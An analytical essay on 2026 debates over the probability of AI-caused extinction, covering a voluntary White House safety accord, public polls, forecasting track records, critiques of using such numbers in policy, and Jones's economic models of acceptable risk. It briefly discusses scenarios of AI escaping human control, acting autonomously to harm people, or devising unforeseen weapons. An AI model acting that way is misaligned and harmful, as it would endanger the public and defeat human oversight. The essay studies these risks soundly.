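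Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and six technology leaders signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to hire an outside auditor, and to give the results to an independent committee of its board.

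Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside audits resemble the first of Amodei's three steps, but the accord has nothing like his limits on the rate of progress.

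By November, Trump had moved from denying the danger to acknowledging it, but he still opposed strict rules. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

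On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If such statements can help win a lawsuit, company lawyers will have a reason to discourage them, and the public may hear fewer honest estimates.

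At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to the point where AI improves itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), includes a plan to seek such an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

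### Who cited a probability

Journalists used the numbers much more than politicians did. The Los Angeles Times put Hubinger's 10% in a headline, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explained "p(doom)" to readers of a consumer technology site. Bloomberg looked for a better-supported estimate and reported the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. It concluded that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the odds were still worryingly high.

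Cruz, Sanders and King Charles all expressed alarm without giving a percentage. According to Newsit.gr's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, the King warned of a possible "existential risk" if AI fell into the wrong hands. For Sanders, the important fact was that the people building AI admitted they were afraid, an argument that works equally well whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

One supporter of a pause, quoted in Common Dreams, argued that "even a 5% chance" of a released bioweapon, an entrenched dictatorship or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy would be too great. He used 5% as a threshold for action, not an estimate of the risk, and none of the three disasters would necessarily cause extinction. A critic could accept the threshold but doubt that the chance is that high, or accept that it is and argue that a pause would carry larger risks.

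In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, whose 25% estimate appears on many lists, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to treating p(doom) as a property of the technology, but a person can still estimate one probability for a world with strict rules and another for a world without them. Amodei's argument that legislation would lower the risk implies that the first probability is lower than the second.

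### Other insiders and the skeptics

Two more safety researchers gave estimates higher than Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50% assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, while Alex Turner put the risk at one in three within ten years. These estimates may be closer than they look, because someone who agreed with Irving and saw a two in three chance of superintelligence arriving early enough for any disaster to happen within ten years would also put the risk over that period at about one in three (0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.33).

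Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, questioned Coxon's expertise, joking that asking him about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Coxon had worked on pretraining, not safety, and had joined Anthropic only in May. This criticism doesn't apply to Hubinger, Irving or Turner. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

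Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more fundamental objection, telling CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. She also doubted particular scenarios. Nuclear facilities, for example, are not connected to the public internet, and whoever planted the Stuxnet worm in Iran's nuclear program had to bring it in on a USB drive.

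Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that AI could easily produce a deadly virus. Assembling one requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and a single mistake can ruin the result. He noted that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but such weapons are rare because governments control the materials.

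Nate Soares replied in the same article that the details are irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop weapons by methods people can't foresee. Xing called such appeals "handwaving" and wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes policy.

Xing's evidence about laboratories and supply chains is a good reason to doubt that present models could kill everyone. It is a weaker reply to Soares, because the controls Xing describes have only ever had to stop humans. But if the method is unforeseeable, as Soares argues, nobody can check whether it would work, and listeners have to rely on a general belief about what superior intelligence can achieve. People who disagree about that will give very different probabilities, and discussing viruses or missiles won't bring their estimates much closer.

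### What pollsters asked

From September 13 to 15, Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

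Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though such harm could be far smaller than extinction.

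Much of this worry was already present in 2023 polls. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people, about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov found less concern when it asked a different question in another poll that year.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
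| YouGov, 2023 | Concern about AI ending the human race | 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned, 10% impossible |
| YouGov, July 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% yes in each party |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

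Differences in wording could account for the whole increase from the 46% who were concerned in the first row to the 73% in the last. "Potentially threaten" covers more than "end", and the two 2023 polls differ from each other by about as much as the first and last rows do.

In 2023, YouGov tested whether the wording and position of its question affected the results. An earlier version could have suggested that AI was able to end humanity, and it came after a question that mentioned experts' fears. YouGov changed both the wording and the position, and the results were almost identical. Those features are therefore unlikely to have produced the concern, though this doesn't make the results comparable with those from another company's question.

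YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, so two groups that had been about equally worried are now 17 points apart. Two data points are not enough to tell whether liberals became more worried before or after Coxon's post.

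Commentators nevertheless stressed how similar the parties were, mostly citing Politico's poll. In that poll, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's chose "almost certain". The two groups differed more on the milder answers, and in total about 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. That gap is smaller than YouGov's, perhaps because Politico divided people by vote and YouGov by ideology.

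Garfinkle writes that people had become far more afraid. The polls support this for liberals, but not clearly for the country as a whole. In a Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, about the same as in March. Statements by politicians and company heads changed much more visibly in September than the public's answers did.

### Why "concerned" is not a probability

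None of these results can be turned into a p(doom), because people attach different numbers to the same words. Some would call a 20% chance of extinction a "moderate risk", while others would use the phrase for 2%, since even a small probability is frightening when everyone's life is at stake. Two made-up sets of numbers show how much the implied p(doom) depends on what people mean by the words.

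| Assumed meaning | "Almost certain" (17%) | "Significant" (20%) | "Moderate" (26%) | All others (37%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher numbers | 95% | 50% | 20% | 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Lower numbers | 90% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Both are reasonable readings of the same poll, but one median is ten times the other. The means are closer only because the 17% who chose "almost certain" add about 15 or 16 percentage points to each. Some of them may have meant it literally, and others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI.

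Concern is even further from a probability, because it also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much a person thinks about it. A parent can be very concerned about a danger to a child that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Someone else could put the risk of extinction at 20% but answer "not so concerned" because they expect it after their lifetime or think they can do nothing about it. If the question has no deadline, it's also unclear whether a person who is concerned fears the next ten years or the distant future.

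Asking the public for percentages would not solve the problem by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates showed that the answers can depend enormously on the format and the examples given. Many people have probably never considered the question before a pollster asks it, so they make up an answer on the spot.

### Fear and priorities

People can agree that a danger exists and still worry more about other things. In the 2023 YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction by the number of people at least somewhat concerned about each. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents harming it, although Hubinger and Amodei were mainly warning about the second danger in September.

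The action people favor on AI depends heavily on the choices a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% favored pausing AI development and 31% favored continuing. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the CBS poll, very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In YouGov's July 2023 poll, 72% preferred slowing AI development down to speeding it up.

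In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% of the sample therefore saw that risk and did not choose a pause. They may have doubted that a pause would work, worried about China, or expected benefits worth the danger.

About half of the poll's respondents thought company leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. But in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The White House accord, signed the day before Quinnipiac published those results, left safety standards to the companies.

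## Whether the numbers can be tested and should guide decisions

A voluntary safety accord is far too weak if Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is about right, but hardly necessary if Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is. People usually settle disagreements between forecasters by waiting to see who was more accurate, which works badly for rare events and worse for extinction.

### What an uneventful decade would show

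Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by September 2036, another gives 10%, and everyone is still alive on that date. Their Brier scores (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores better) are:

(0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

The forecaster who said 1% scores better, but by less than 0.01. On an ordinary question, such as who will win an election, a forecaster who gave the eventual winner a 70% chance scores 0.09 and one who said 60% scores 0.16, a gap seven times as large. Both forecasters of catastrophe also expected to survive, since even the more worried one thought it 90% likely. Someone who said 0% for no good reason would have scored better than either of them.

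A shorter wait shows even less. If the risk is the same every year, 10% per decade is about 1.05% a year, and 1% per decade is about 0.1% a year. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a quiet year is under each estimate:

0.9895 / 0.9990 ≈ 0.99

Someone who found the two estimates equally believable would give the higher one a 49.8% chance of being right after one year without a disaster, and 47.6% after ten. They would need about three centuries without a disaster to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Most people who worry about AI expect the risk to rise when far more capable systems arrive, so they would learn very little from disaster-free years before then.

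### Track records and rare events

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasters' records on other questions, whose outcomes are known, can show whose extinction estimate to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows and reports the true probability. A second forecaster, G, does the same but never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

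F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that F would score better than G, organizers would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. G's habit affects only one question in a hundred and worsens G's score very little on those, so luck on the other questions hides the effect.

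Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events, because the test requires a huge number of forecasts only if most of them are about common events. Suppose two people forecast the same 300 unrelated events, and one gives each a 1% chance while the other gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If none of the events happens, the first person is probably wrong, since there would be only a 5% chance of that if the 1% forecasts were right (0.99³⁰⁰). But this would test only a general habit, and someone could be well calibrated about rare floods and still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

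They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters toward high numbers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible does best by reporting the mean, 3.7%, although the middle value is 1%. It's debatable whether this counts as inflation, because 3.7% is also the probability this person should use when betting.

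### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had known answers. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of how the participants had done. Four of the outcomes concerned AI progress, and both groups had thought them unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
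|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but this is weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because every row reflects the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected.

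Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

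Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters typically failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur. For extinction, no one could ever observe the "nothing will change" rule to be wrong, because no one would be left to check.

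The institute then divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation between accuracy and the estimates was close to zero, so nobody can use the participants' records to choose between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. But many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to a person's judgment of AI. On the AI questions alone, the group that was more worried about AI had been less wrong.

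More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

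Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. The largest error concerned research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

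Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine and didn't combine them into a single score, so another writer could have made forecasters look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for software engineering and simple computer tasks were also fairly close. The one large miss was on a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. People who follow AI closely can apparently forecast some benchmarks well a year ahead, but when forecasters were badly wrong about what AI could do, they had nearly always underestimated it.

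### From capabilities to catastrophe

Superforecasters have given low estimates of AI risk and have also underestimated AI progress. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose credibility when they call AI "all hype". If a low estimate depends on the belief that powerful AI is far away, evidence that it is close should raise the estimate.

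Conditional forecasts give some idea of how large the correction should be. Superforecasters in the XPT raised their median for extinction about fourfold when they assumed AGI by 2070, and those on the LEAP panel roughly doubled their estimate of a global catastrophe when they assumed rapid progress. Superforecasters who fully accepted that they had been wrong about the speed of AI progress might therefore raise their estimates by a factor of two to four, but their estimates would still be well below the experts'.

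The remaining gap concerns what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores are poor evidence about either. A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This is some evidence that AI's large effects on the world, including any catastrophe, will lag behind its test scores. That evidence would be much weaker if the economy changed suddenly in the next few years.

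Counting the harm AI has already done doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

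Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay in 2026, when p(doom) had become front-page news. They object to using forecasts of AI risk to guide public policy, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgment.

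Insurers estimate risk from a set of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

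Hickman responds that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge what might provoke another nuclear attack. She also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While commentators disagreed about whether it would happen, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, and the invasion began on February 24. This is a good example of how a changing forecast can be useful, but it is less helpful for judging forecasts of extinction, because invasions have happened many times and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border.

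A reliable theory can take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison is much less reliable than the physics of impacts and doesn't address loss of control.

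Hickman accepts the contrast but argues that a government dividing money between asteroids, climate change and AI still has to compare them, and that rough evidence about a much larger risk may matter more to that decision than a precise estimate of a tiny one. Governments regularly act on expert judgment in foreign policy and defense, where nobody has a validated model. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those judgments at least concern familiar kinds of events.

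That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the XPT, after months of discussion, an AI expert at the 75th percentile still put the probability of extinction at least 100 times as high as a superforecaster at the 25th percentile did. The written rationales were mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Averaging doesn't help if most forecasters share a bias, and the essay suggests several reasons they might. For example, people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

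The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making an estimate. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has made one, and listeners have to guess what it is. Hickman cites a study in which 23 NATO officers attached widely varying probabilities to the same everyday phrases. People misunderstand numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan's "optimistic" 15%, which is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That puts their limit at around 0.015%, so they also find a number useful for explaining what they mean.

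Narayanan and Kapoor argue that weak estimates don't justify restrictive policies, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, and prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

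Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, answered that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. The essay says restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can know that. Englander would add a second test, which is whether a policy also does good if the risk turns out to be high. The principle about freedom has a similar difficulty. Building a system that might kill people exposes them to a danger they never agreed to, and they could reasonably reject the developer's belief that it is safe.

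The essay makes a strong case against basing a law on one particular number, because no court or parliament could check whether 10% is more accurate than 1%. Its case for leaving development unrestricted is much weaker, since that choice also depends on a belief about the risk. Its advice to trust forecasting experts over AI experts, if anyone, also looks worse now, because the institute later found the two groups equally accurate overall and the AI experts less wrong about AI.

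### Forecasts of things people can choose

Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Tim Harford, a columnist at the Financial Times, notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. He also doubts that an accurate number would be enough to guide decisions. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known what to build.

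P(doom) has the same limitation. A government that learned the risk was exactly 6% still wouldn't know whether to guard biology laboratories, power grids or the AI companies' own computers. Harford wonders whether swapping estimates is a way to start serious conversations about regulation or a way to avoid them. It can be either, depending on whether people who give different estimates, such as 1% and 60%, go on to discuss their reasons.

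The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the attention paid to such forecasts is itself dangerous. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may freeze or give more power to whoever promises to keep them safe. So far, the warnings haven't led Americans to trust the companies, and most still distrusted the companies' leaders in Quinnipiac's September poll. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her view that everyone is clueless.

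Her more important objection is that the future "doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can change the outcome, because it concerns the behavior of companies, governments and voters, who can read it and act differently.

This can make a low estimate misleading. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone is confident that a space agency will deflect it, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose the risk is 2% under strict rules and 10% without them, and a forecaster thinks the rules have a 90% chance of passing. The overall forecast is then:

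0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

If a politician saw the 2.8% figure, decided the danger was small and voted down the rules, the risk would rise to 10%. A reader of Hanania's newsletter raises the same problem with optimistic forecasts in general, because some may already assume that governments will step in.

A better question is how much a particular policy would change the risk. This is harder to answer for AI than for climate change, where forecasters can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. A world with no AI safety work isn't realistic, because companies work on making their systems controllable partly to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. But forecasters can compare two realistic policies, such as current law and a licensing system, and the difference between the two estimates is what a lawmaker needs. Probabilities can therefore be useful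 here, although the reader with the asteroid example concluded otherwise.

### How much risk would be worth taking

How precise an estimate has to be depends on the decision. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use AI to get rich quickly but might be wiped out in any year that it does so. It should continue as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from running the AI a little longer, and the right side is the gain. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens at v(c) = g/δ.

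In the United States, economists value a year of life at about $250,000, and average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is now roughly 6. Jones supposes that AI would bring growth of 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which makes g/δ equal to 10. On these assumptions, society should use the AI until v, which rises as people get richer, reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth. With today's consumption set to 1, Jones's formulas for the first two cases give:

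γ = 1: 6 + ln(c) = 10, so c = e⁴ ≈ 55

γ = 2: 7c − 1 = 10, so c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57

At 10% growth, consumption rises 57% in 4.5 years and 55-fold in 40 years. The total risk is 1 − e^(−δT), where T is the number of years.

| γ | Consumption rises to | Years of using the AI | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

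If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. At a yearly risk of 1%, with γ at 1, society should use it for 40 years. No forecaster's record could show which risk figure is right.

Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and doesn't offer the results as advice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* complained that words would have done just as well, because so many of the inputs are unknown or matters of opinion. But words wouldn't have shown how sharply the answer changes between γ = 1 and γ = 2. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. This is a more serious limitation, because many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

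The model also assumes that one decision-maker chooses for everybody. Poor people gain more from extra income, so they might accept more risk than rich people. The people designing AI may also be unusually willing to take risks, as Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute.

### Whether 2% and 17% call for the same policy

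Another reader of Hanania's newsletter argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction should lead to very similar policies, because the sensible response to either is to try to make the risk far smaller. If that is right, much of the argument over p(doom) is unnecessary.

Jones's paper includes a second model that can test this, in which society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. In one version people live as long as they do now, and in the other AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* puts γ at about 1.5 in measurements of real people, and the figures in the row for that value come from Jones's formula.

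| γ | Highest acceptable risk, same lifespan | Highest acceptable risk, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If AI would greatly extend life, both 2% and 17% are below the limit in every row, so society should adopt it at either risk. Longer lives make such a difference because they directly offset the risk of death, while extra consumption matters less as people get richer. Without that benefit, society should still adopt the AI at either risk if γ is close to 1. If γ is 3, it should refuse the AI at both, though 2% is only just over the limit. If γ is 1.5 or 2, the values nearest to the measurements, society should adopt the AI at 2% and refuse it at 17%.

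In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers spending to reduce the risk rather than a single choice of whether to build AI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

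Jones's main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk and that the danger comes after ten years. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a 1% risk and 8.3% for a 0.5% risk. For the reader's two numbers, the same equation gives about 23% of GDP for a 2% risk and 45% for a 17% risk, although 17% is far outside the range Jones studied. A risk more than eight times as large justifies only about twice the spending because the cheapest and most effective safety work comes first and each further sacrifice hurts more. Both figures are far above current spending. Growiec and Prettner also find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety.

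Narayanan and Kapoor warn against a version of this reasoning that resembles Pascal's wager. If extinction is almost infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, even a tiny risk outweighs everything else. Jones avoids this problem by counting only people alive today, so his result depends on the probability. Under his main assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, which means someone who agrees with LeCun should spend nothing. The exact probability matters much less to people who put the risk at several percent.

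How much to spend on reducing AI risk depends on how well the spending works as well as on the probability of catastrophe. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or the money would have done little to reduce it. Evidence about whether safety research works could therefore change the right budget as much as a better estimate of p(doom) would.

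Two people who put the risk at 2% and 17% should agree to spend heavily on safety and still disagree about whether to build the system. If spending can remove no more than half of the risk, it lowers 2% to about 1.2% and 17% to about 9%. With γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, which only the first person's estimate would meet. If waiting would let researchers reduce the risk further, the person who says 17% has a much stronger reason to wait.
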